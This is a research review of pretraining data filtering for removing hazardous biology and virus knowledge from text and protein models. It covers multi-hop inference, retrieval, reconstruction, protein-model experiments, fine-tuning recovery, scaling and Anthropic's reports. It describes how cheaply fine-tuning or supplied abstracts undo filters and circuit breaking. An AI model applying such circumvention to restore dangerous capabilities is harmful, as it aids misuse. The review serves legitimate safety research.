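Suppose a filter deletes every text that says which scientists were born in cities on the river Vistula. It keeps a page that says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and another that says Warsaw lies on the Vistula, because neither page alone connects a scientist to the river. Together, the two pages imply that Curie was born in a city on the Vistula. Researchers call "Was Curie born in a city on the Vistula?" a two-hop question, because answering it requires one step from Curie to Warsaw and another from Warsaw to the river.

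A model that can write out its reasoning can easily answer by recalling Warsaw, writing it down, and then recalling the river. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps inside the network. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls this latent multi-hop reasoning, in which the model relies on what it learned from documents in training and can't consult any while answering. Most of the experiments below test only immediate answers, so they can underestimate what a model would infer if it could write out its reasoning.

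### Experiments on combining separate documents

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities, which were given code names such as City 50337. Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements reveal that City 50337 is Paris only when combined. Asked to name the cities, the models were right 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. The models also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, a task that requires the further step of linking the city to its cuisine.

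Other tasks gave mixed results. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, the models could write down the formulas of many simple mathematical functions. They were much worse at combining two functions they had inferred, even though they had practised such combinations with other functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function after another and by 20% when adding or subtracting two. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

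Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those inferences would be far more complex. That is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. A more lasting limitation is that the models had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to infer that a code name referred to it. A filtered model would have to infer something that its training data never mentioned under any name.

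Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on individual invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had appeared in the two-step training. If it had seen the second fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although it could recall both facts.

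The model fails these questions because of the order of its layers. The lower layers work out the linking item (Warsaw in the example above), and the upper layers then have to find the second fact. But from training on single facts, the upper layers have learned only to pass on answers that the lower layers have found. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same layers twice, the second pass could look up the second fact, and the model did much better on the questions it had failed.

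That remedy may not work in ordinary pretraining. Experiments of this kind usually train a model to predict only the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models on every token and tested them on questions whose linking item had appeared in no two-step training example. Both a standard model and one that repeated its layers answered almost none of them. A new design, which feeds the linking item into the second pass as if it were an input word, solved nearly all of them in two of its three versions when trained to predict only the answers. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model could still recall both facts.

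These results are encouraging for filtering, at least when the model answers immediately. The conclusions a developer wants to prevent appear nowhere in the training data, so the model has not been trained to draw them. But the difficulty is in looking up the second fact without writing anything down. Once a model writes "Warsaw", it only has to answer a question about Warsaw, which it can do from memory.

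### What a test of implied facts would need

A classifier that scores documents one at a time can't detect a dangerous conclusion that depends on combining two harmless documents. Checking every combination is impractical, since 10,000 retained facts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Developers would instead have to test whether the trained model can reach a sample of these conclusions.

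The usual scores give limited information about what a filtered model can infer. The near-chance cloze scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that the filtered models had neither stored most of the answers nor worked them out from the biology left in their training data. But a cloze test doesn't let a model reason in writing.

A proper test would need conclusions that appear nowhere in the training data, and the easiest way to guarantee this is to invent the facts. Researchers could write premises about hundreds of imaginary people and places and add them to the pretraining data in separate documents. They would include both premises for a random half of the conclusions and only one premise for the other half. The second half would show how often the model guesses correctly. For example, a model that has never read where Warsaw lies might still name the Vistula because it is Poland's best-known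 river. Because the conclusions are assigned at random, a single training run would be enough to compare the two groups.

The researchers would also have to test each premise separately, because a model can't combine facts it never learned. Suppose it knows the first premise 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time, independently. It then knows both for 56% of the conclusions. On questions with four options, a model that always combined what it knew and otherwise guessed would score:

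0.56 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 67%

A model that never combined facts would score 25%. Without the premise scores, a result of 40% could mean that the model often fails to combine facts or that it never learned many of them. Every question should have two versions, one that requires an immediate answer and one that allows written reasoning.

Tests with invented facts would measure how readily a model draws conclusions, but not whether a particular filter has left in the premises for a dangerous conclusion. To check the filter, specialists would have to take a sample of target facts and search the retained text for premises that imply them. If they found premises for few of the facts, even a model that reasons well could infer few of them from that text.

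### Information supplied at the time of use

A model that can look something up doesn't need to remember or infer it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in WMDP's target domain. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested each model with and without the abstract.

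The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when given the abstract. A model that has never learned virology can still read a paragraph about it, because reading depends on general language ability, which the filter leaves intact.

This is the easiest case of looking something up. The researchers chose the right abstract for every question and designed the questions so that reading it would be enough. A real user's model has to find the source, identify it as relevant, and often combine it with others. Combining facts can be hard even when they are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* describes a test of seven short sentences, which give three people's birth years, say which other people were born in the same years, and ask when one of those others was born. Models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining got about 50% right at best, compared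 with 33% by chance, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage over chance. Larger models with further training can do far more, so a filter's effect on research with a search engine is still an open question. A filtered model might lack the right search terms, or it might pick them up from the first page it finds.

Circuit breaking worked better, and filtered models that had it resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with access to the abstracts, none of the models resisted. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on circuit breaking to stop the model from using answers in the text it is given.

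O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model may add little danger. This is convincing for a fact that someone can find and understand in a minute, but less so when the sources are numerous and technical, because a model can read them faster than a novice and explain them. This weakness of filtering could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could offer everyone the filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers.

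### Can a capable model rebuild what a filter removed?

A more fundamental objection is that filters work only on models too weak to be a concern, because a model that understands the underlying science can work out what was removed. For example, a model trained on nothing about bridges could still design one if it knew how forces act on beams and how strong steel is. Traces of a removed subject also remain in general texts, such as news reports and novels that mention bridges without explaining them. On this view, a developer could prevent reconstruction only by removing the general science or the model's ability to reason, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work.

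The opposing argument is that a model can't use reasoning to recover facts that could easily have been otherwise. Evolution and experiment, rather than general principles, settle many details of biology. Suppose a model needs a particular sequence of 20 DNA letters, out of 4^20, or about a trillion, possibilities. Even if general knowledge lets it guess each letter correctly half the time, its chance of getting the whole sequence right is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to work well at removing precise facts of this kind.

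One of WMDP's sample questions is about the mutations researchers observed in a particular experiment, which a model can hardly derive. Another is about general attributes, which a model could partly work out from common sense. The argument from precise facts is therefore strong for some of the questions used to test filters and weak for others.

Lacking a precise fact also hinders a model less on practical tasks than on exam questions. An exam question accepts one answer, but a practical problem, such as building a bridge, may have many solutions, and the model needs to find only one. A model can also suggest an experiment to measure a missing value, or work out which fact it lacks and look it up. A missing fact is a serious obstacle only if it is hard to find, hard to measure and impossible to work around.

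In an online discussion in July 2026, a reader asked Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues whether filtering would still be useful once models could re-derive missing knowledge. They replied that it would, because a company that runs the model itself can monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions, and because a model that has to rebuild knowledge needs more compute than one that already has it. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that a filtered model will have to reason at length in writing about the target domain, which gives monitoring systems more to examine.

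The point about monitoring holds for private models but not for open-weight ones, which people can run unobserved. The extra compute is a small obstacle. Reading takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to read a million tokens, ignoring the extra compute that very long inputs require. That is about a thousandth of the compute used in the fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*, or roughly five cents at the same prices. Long reasoning by a larger model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

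The two views lead to different predictions if researchers sort the questions in advance. Specialists could try to answer each question from general principles, without references, and label it derivable if they succeed or arbitrary if they fail.

| Experiment | If models can rebuild the knowledge | If precise facts resist derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow much more written reasoning | The filtered model catches up on most questions | It catches up only on derivable questions |
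| Repeat with models that reason better | The gap shrinks on both kinds of question | The gap on arbitrary questions remains |
| Also delete neighbouring sciences | Target scores fall much further | Scores on arbitrary questions barely change |
| Supply the missing facts but no explanation | Little further gain | Most of the gap closes |

*Beyond Data Filtering* provides a little evidence on the third experiment. The stricter of its two Wikipedia filters also deleted neighbouring sciences, but this raised the compute penalty in biology by only one percentage point. The models apparently got little of their remaining knowledge of biology from those subjects. But they were far too small to derive one science from another, so the result isn't evidence against the reconstruction view.

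The other experiments need a filtered model that reasons well and an otherwise identical unfiltered model to measure the gap between them. The *Deep Ignorance* models come in such pairs but reason too poorly, so they would be expected to fail to rebuild virology under either view.

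## Protein and genome models as a graded test

Filters are hard to study in text because subjects overlap and exam questions can reveal their own answers. Models of proteins and genomes largely avoid both problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting letters hidden from it. Natural selection has eliminated most chains that don't fold or work, so a model that predicts the letters well has learned some of the rules that working proteins follow. Genome language models do much the same with the four letters of DNA. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so researchers can define the target domain by biological classification, and they can check a model's predictions against laboratory measurements.

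### Four nested filters

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, reports paired runs of ESM-2, a widely used protein model design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, nearly all of them single amino acids. The researchers removed four sets of proteins from a database of 49.9 million sequences. Each set in the table contains the sets below it.

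| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses and relatives | All viral proteins and non-viral proteins that resemble them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viruses | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Eukaryotic viruses | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Human viruses | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

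The 3-billion-parameter models cover only the two broadest filters and the unfiltered data. As in *Deep Ignorance*, there is one training run per model.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on three tasks. One was masked language modelling, in which they hid one amino acid at a time and measured the model's cross-entropy loss on it. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of ln(20), or 3.0 nats. The test set had 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins, and they removed close matches to these proteins from the training data.

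The second task is to predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories can measure how thousands of single changes affect one protein, for example its stability or a virus's growth, in an experiment called an assay. The model scores a change by how plausible it finds the new amino acid at that position:

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

Spearman's correlation then compares the model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory's. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The main results come from 31 viral and 186 non-viral assays in ProteinGym, a public collection.

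The third task, contact prediction, is to identify amino acids that are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. A simple classifier uses the model's attention values to rank pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein of length L, the score is the share of the L top-ranked pairs that actually touch. The researchers fitted the classifier on 20 non-viral proteins and tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and as many non-viral ones of similar length.

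### A large loss on viruses and almost none elsewhere

The table gives the effect of removing all viral proteins from the data of the largest model.

| Task | Change on viral proteins | Change on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (higher is worse) | +0.173 nats | Within 0.008 nats |
| Correlation with measured mutation effects | −0.124 | Within 0.009 |
| Contact prediction | −2.8 points | +0.6 points |

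Filtering changed the non-viral loss by at most 0.008 nats at every model size, and the loss passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 nats. For comparison, the official 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which trained for more than three times as many steps, has a loss on the non-viral proteins 0.076 nats lower than that of the unfiltered model here, although its training data may have included some of these proteins. The margin is about a quarter of that difference and the largest observed change is about a tenth, so the collateral loss is small even compared with the gain from extra training. The equivalence test accounts for the choice of proteins but not for variation between training runs.

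That variation probably explains the apparent gain in non-viral contact prediction. At 650 million parameters, the non-viral changes under the four filters ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points, and there is no obvious reason why removing viruses should help in one case and hurt in another. The viral loss of 2.8 points is well outside this range.

A fall of 0.124 in correlation is large because even the unfiltered model did not perform very well on viruses. On 18 viral assays that Maiwald and colleagues used in a later experiment, the unfiltered model's correlation was about 0.26, and the model trained without viruses or their relatives scored 0.14.

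Filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness, such as how well a virus grows, more than predictions of protein stability. One plausible reason is that stability depends on rules that hold for all proteins, which a model can learn from bacterial or mammalian proteins. However, the two kinds of prediction were tested with different assays, which may differ in difficulty.

Non-viral relatives also contributed to the ability the filter targets. Removing them raised the largest model's viral loss by a further 0.086 nats, half as much again as removing the viruses alone. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, by contrast, removing the sciences next to biology barely affected the loss on biology. About 82% of what the broadest protein filter removes is not viral, which would be a precision of 18% for a text filter, yet non-viral loss changed by at most 0.006 nats.

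The narrowest filter had a larger effect per deleted sequence. At 650 million parameters, removing only human viruses raised the loss across all viral proteins by 0.102 nats, while removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed and left predictions for other viruses nearly unchanged.

### One virus family behind the average

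Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 78% of the rise in the largest model's loss on viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. But they make up only 18% of the viral test proteins and, by the published counts, 3% of the viral sequences removed. The next table shows the effect of removing all viruses at 650 million parameters, with the viral test proteins divided into groups that don't overlap.

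| Group | Test proteins | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human viruses not on a control list | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The average over all five groups is 0.125 nats, but it depends heavily on how many proteins the researchers drew from each group. If they had drawn proteins in proportion to the sequences removed, the average would have been at most about 0.07 nats. More importantly, a developer who read only the average would overestimate the effect on the viruses on biosecurity control lists, which are the main reason for having a filter.

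The mutation results have the same pattern. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus assays, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.481. The evidence doesn't clearly show a fall for any other family, and on the nine influenza assays the fall was only 0.018. Leaving out the retroviruses reduces the average fall from 0.124 across all 31 assays to 0.072 across the other 25.

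Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on them, compared with 1.64 on the next-best family. Across families, filtering tended to hurt predictions more where the unfiltered model had done better. A small effect on a dangerous virus may therefore mean either that the filter failed or that the unfiltered model was already poor at predicting that virus. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses*, which compares eight models on 47 viral assays, finds that their performance differs markedly between viral and non-viral proteins.

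More assays would make results for single families more reliable. *ViroGym* (Zhou, Golob and colleagues, 2026) collects 79 assays for viruses of eukaryotes, with 552,937 mutated sequences. No one has yet used it to compare filtered and unfiltered twins.

### What it costs to restore the lost ability

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had missed, checking every few hundred steps whether they had caught up with the unfiltered models. Recovering the viral loss at 3 billion parameters cost the most, taking 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, or $47 to $79. Recovering the average correlation with mutation effects took less than half as much compute, or about $16 to $23. A few assays lagged, but after the full course of retraining, each model was still more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model on at most two of 45 viral assays.

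At 650 million parameters, retraining left the loss on non-viral proteins 0.011 to 0.026 nats higher once the viral ability had returned. This increase is larger than the one the filter had caused, but small compared with the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats that retraining closed.

To test how much of the lost ability harmless data could restore, the researchers trained the largest models to rank mutations using only laboratory results for non-viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation on viral assays rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came from training on the task, which helps any model. Researchers who hadn't given the unfiltered model the same training would have mistaken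 this improvement for the return of filtered knowledge.

### ESM3-open, a released model with a twin

ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data because they resembled viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. That is about 0.4% of the 2.78 billion natural proteins given in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The developers also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can include in a prompt to describe a protein's function.

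The developers trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of compute. On 28 viral assays, filtering lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17, while on 189 non-viral assays it lowered it only from 0.46 to 0.45. Maiwald and colleagues found similar differences with another architecture and other data, so either result is less likely to be an accident of a single training run. The filtered model did no better on viruses than BLOSUM62, a fixed table of how often one amino acid replaces another in related proteins.

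The filter affected predictions of viral protein structure much less. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, ESM3-open reached 0.63 and its unfiltered counterpart 0.66. Perhaps folding, like stability, follows rules that a model can learn from other organisms' proteins. A developer who tested only structure would have concluded that the filter hardly worked.

### Evo 2, a released model without one

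Arc Institute's retrospective *Evo 2* reports that leaving viruses of eukaryotes out of the training data weakened the genome model's predictions about human viruses, and that its output for pathogenic viral proteins was effectively random. Two outside studies of the 7-billion-parameter version are limited in what they can establish because there is no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

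Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well models predict viral sequences, mutation effects and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 29 processor-hours raised its average correlation with mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei and colleagues ignore the sign of each correlation, so a model that ranked mutations backwards would also score well, and their figures are not comparable with those of Maiwald and colleagues.

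The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely closed the gap to models trained without a filter. However, its comparison model is the official ESM-2, which works with proteins instead of DNA and is weak on viruses. The share of the lost ability that fine-tuning restored depends on what an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored, and no such model exists. The share is 96% if that score would have been 0.17, and 36% if it would have been 0.40.

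Wei and colleagues also used a small sample of laboratory results to fit a simple readout, or probe, to Evo 2's internal activations, without fine-tuning the model. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with mutation effects, and those of a similar probe had a correlation of 0.46 with the virulence of influenza strains in mice. The researchers infer that the model acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

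The evidence for that inference is thin. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a text model and not a DNA model, reached about 0.10 on mutation effects and 0.26 on virulence, so a good part of each score comes from the probe's training examples. The rest could come from general biology. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can separate viral from cellular proteins using the activations of ESM3-open, which was trained without viral sequences. A useful signal about viruses therefore doesn't show that viral data got past the filter, because the model may have inferred it from permitted data. Probing an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would show whether the filter had reduced the signal.

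Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used a better control. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses and a control copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, to separate the effect of the sensitive data from that of extra training. They measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA. On 12 human viruses left out of the fine-tuning, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. The copy trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on its training genomes, so much of what it learned was specific to those genomes.

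The same copy was also slightly better than chance at predicting which mutations help an unseen virus escape antibodies. Its AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The control did no better than chance, so the sensitive data probably contributed to the model's predictive ability.

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses improved its predictions more for close relatives of those viruses than for distant ones. After fine-tuning on a group of closely related viruses, the model soon predicted a left-out member of the group about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. When the left-out virus was a more distant relative, perplexity fell by about 20% in one test and did not fall significantly in another. This fits the small gains on the 12 unseen viruses and the finding that narrow protein filters mostly affect the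 families they remove.

None of these results shows that an attacker could readily use the models. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call a correlation of about 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. Filtering may also make little difference if other tools can do the same job. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* finds that older methods, which compare a protein with its known relatives, perform about as well on viral proteins as protein language models do.

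### What carries over to text

The near absence of collateral loss in protein models is probably a best case for language models. Each protein is a separate record labeled with its organism, so a filter can remove viral proteins without removing anything else. Web pages have no such label and often mix subjects. The protein results suggest that much of the collateral loss from text filters comes from this mixing and from poor labels, although biology and medicine may also overlap more than viral and cellular proteins do.

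The effort needed to recover a removed capability also doesn't generalise to language models, because viral sequences are mostly public and ready to train on, unlike the text needed to retrain a language model. ESM-2 fills in hidden letters and can't reason through a problem in writing, so its failure to generalise from one virus family to another is weak evidence that a language model couldn't derive a missing fact. Laboratory measurements are a firmer standard than exam answers, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects these measurements to biological risk.

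The retrovirus result also applies to text. If a filter works on one biology topic but fails on the most dangerous one, an average over WMDP's biology questions could hide the failure, which is another reason to publish scores by category.

The recovery curves also bear on the claim that text filters resist retraining. O'Brien and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at 0.055% of the number of pretraining tokens, when their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered ones. The largest protein model needed between 0.25% and 0.42% to undo the filter's effect on its viral loss. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 0.055%, they would also have reported that their filter resisted retraining.

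## Whether the trade-off improves in larger models

The protein models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the filtered language models whose sizes we know had at most 6.9 billion. Developers want to know how a filter affects frontier models, the most capable of their time, which are trained with thousands of times more compute than these. Experiments on small models suggest that filters work better as models grow, but Anthropic and OpenAI have reported disappointing results from their own attempts.

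### Why filters look better at larger sizes

Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown in medicine rose with model size, whether they filtered documents or tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, it reached about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Compute in their series grows roughly with the square of model size, so we can restate the first figure as a size:

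1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

The document-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a fifth of its parameters.

Roland and colleagues covered a wider range, with seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and training data that grew in proportion. Specialist text made up about 1% of the data, split evenly between their usual four subjects. Filtering removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp but kept virology. As the models grew, their compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, while the ratios on general text and virology changed little. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Because virology was kept, the evidence that filters remove biological knowledge better in larger models comes mainly from Rathi and Radford's medical experiments.

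Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the trend. A small model gets better at predicting specialist papers mostly by learning grammar, common words and the usual layout of papers. It can learn all of this from general text, so a small filtered model keeps up with an unfiltered one. A larger model has already learned these patterns, and improves more by learning facts and methods that only specialist text teaches. This explanation is speculative but testable. If it is right, specialist terms should account for a growing share of the filtered model's extra loss as models get larger.

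Part of the trend may come from converting loss into compute. If a filter always raises the loss by 0.25 nats and α, the exponent in the scaling law, is 0.1, the slowdown is 2.0-fold for a small model whose unfiltered loss is 3.5 and 2.6-fold for a larger one whose unfiltered loss is 2.5. The slowdown grows even though the increase in loss is the same. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter behaved much like this, raising the loss on medical answers by 1.2 to 1.4 nats at all four sizes with no clear trend. But with their token filter the increase in nats did grow with model size, and in the protein models it was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 650 million.

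Roland and colleagues also report that larger filtered models resist retraining better. They fine-tuned every model on the same amount of text, about 0.5 million tokens per removed subject. That is 22% of the text on each subject in the unfiltered 50-million-parameter model's training data, but only 0.2% at 5 billion parameters. Because this percentage falls about a hundredfold, the fine-tuning would probably restore less in larger models even if they were no more resistant, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this pattern. Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining filtered models needed to catch up, as a share of pretraining compute, and found that this share fell as the models grew.

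For the trade-off to improve, collateral loss must also stay small, and there is less evidence about that. Roland and colleagues give one figure for all general text, and scientific papers make up only about 1% of that text in training, so damage to other branches of physics, for example, would barely affect that figure. Glarou and Jaggi measured an adjacent domain and found that the loss in biology stayed at about a quarter to a third of the loss in medicine from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. So the effect on the target domain seems to grow with scale, but nobody has shown that the loss in the closest subjects shrinks relative to it.

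### A wider gap can accompany greater ability

A filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart while becoming more capable in the target domain. Rathi and Radford describe their result as a difference in scaling exponents, meaning that filtered models also improve with compute, but more slowly. If C is compute, we can write the two losses on target text as:

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

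filtered loss = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute at which an unfiltered model matches the filtered one. That compute grows as C^(β/α), and the slowdown grows as C^(1 − β/α). Both rise as long as β is above zero. The table assumes that β is half of α and that the two curves start from the same point.

| Compute used for the filtered model | Slowdown | Compute of the matching unfiltered model |
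|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1 |
| 100 | 10× | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000× | 1,000 |

The filter appears a hundred times as effective in the last row as in the second, yet the filtered model in the last row is as good in the target domain as an unfiltered model with a hundred times as much compute as the one matched in the second row. Filtering therefore works for a developer who wants the filtered model to lag behind the unfiltered one, but it will eventually not be enough for a developer who wants to keep the model below a fixed level of danger.

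*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest pretraining runs. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. To limit a frontier model to that level of biological knowledge, a filter would have to slow its learning of biology about 22,000-fold. Document filtering produced a 30-fold slowdown in Rathi and Radford's largest model. Estimating whether the slowdown would grow enough at the frontier requires extrapolating over six orders of magnitude of compute.

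Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples that a search tool supplies. They also point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

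### What Anthropic reports

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company did not consider filtering the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is appealing because neither a jailbreak nor the theft of a model's weights can release knowledge the model lacks.

Wei writes that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in that area. Broader filters had mixed results. He thinks more research could have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He isn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss. He also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with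 tools instead of relying on what they remember. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei limits his conclusion to these weapons and says filtering may suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

Wei's statement may be compatible with the earlier Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction with no significant harm to useful abilities. That reduction was only 2.9 percentage points, so someone could reasonably describe it as a third of the model's dangerous knowledge or as a small effect. Wei gives no figures to compare with theirs.

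Chen and colleagues asked how much a filter changes a score, whereas Anthropic has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release under a given set of safeguards. Its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons and use them. According to one participant in an online discussion of Wei's statement, Anthropic filtered some weapons-related text from Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below that level, but could not conclude that it had succeeded.

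Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 does not mention a filter when describing the biological tests, but the results fit this story. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considers acceptable, but close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat them on 18. Anthropic considers the grading unreliable, and a difference of one question would mean little anyway. Opus 4 did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 on long virology tasks. If there was a filter, it did not stop ability from rising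 between generations, but we would need an unfiltered Opus 4 to tell how much further ability would have risen without it.

Tools may explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and academic researchers. Anthropic gives its models search and research tools when testing them for dangerous knowledge, while most studies of filtering have models answer from memory. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about a paper once they could read its abstract. The same filter could therefore be effective when models answer from memory and weak when they have tools, as in Anthropic's tests.

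Anthropic has since said little about filtering in its released models. Its Transparency Hub describes the filtering of Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data only in general terms, with deduplication as an example. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about Roland and colleagues' removable modules, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. The company has not used the modules in any Claude model and isn't sure that it ever will. It also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

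### O'Brien's reply and a model for vetted scientists

Kyle O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but argued that nobody should change their mind about filtering because of it, since too much is missing. Wei does not say how the fall in dangerous abilities compared with the loss in neighbouring subjects, or whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages. O'Brien also asked what replaced the deleted documents, a choice that mattered a good deal in his own models, and whether Anthropic tried to repair any damage with further training on safe text.

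Two of his other questions are directly relevant to scale. He asks whether Anthropic used textbook questions, such as those in WMDP and MMLU, or expert-developed tasks in which a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own. He also asks whether the company ran the experiments it draws conclusions from or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's wording doesn't settle the second question, particularly where he says what a broader filter would "likely" have required. O'Brien expects crude filters to struggle with precise removal, but he thinks the public evidence is too immature to show how precise a good filter could be.

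He also proposes a way to limit the harm filtering does to science. A company would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would serve more than 99% of users and might know biology up to the first year of a PhD. The other would train further on the deleted text and serve only people who register in advance, such as biologists. If few users need the dangerous knowledge for their work, removing it from the general version does little harm to science.

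This would be much cheaper than pretraining two models, because both versions share almost all of their training. The removable adapters that Roland and colleagues tested are similar. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, models pretrained on general text and given the virology adapter closely matched a model trained on virology throughout pretraining. Models can relearn filtered knowledge with little training, which limits how well a filter protects an open-weight model but helps here, because the developer has the deleted text and can restore the knowledge whenever it wants.

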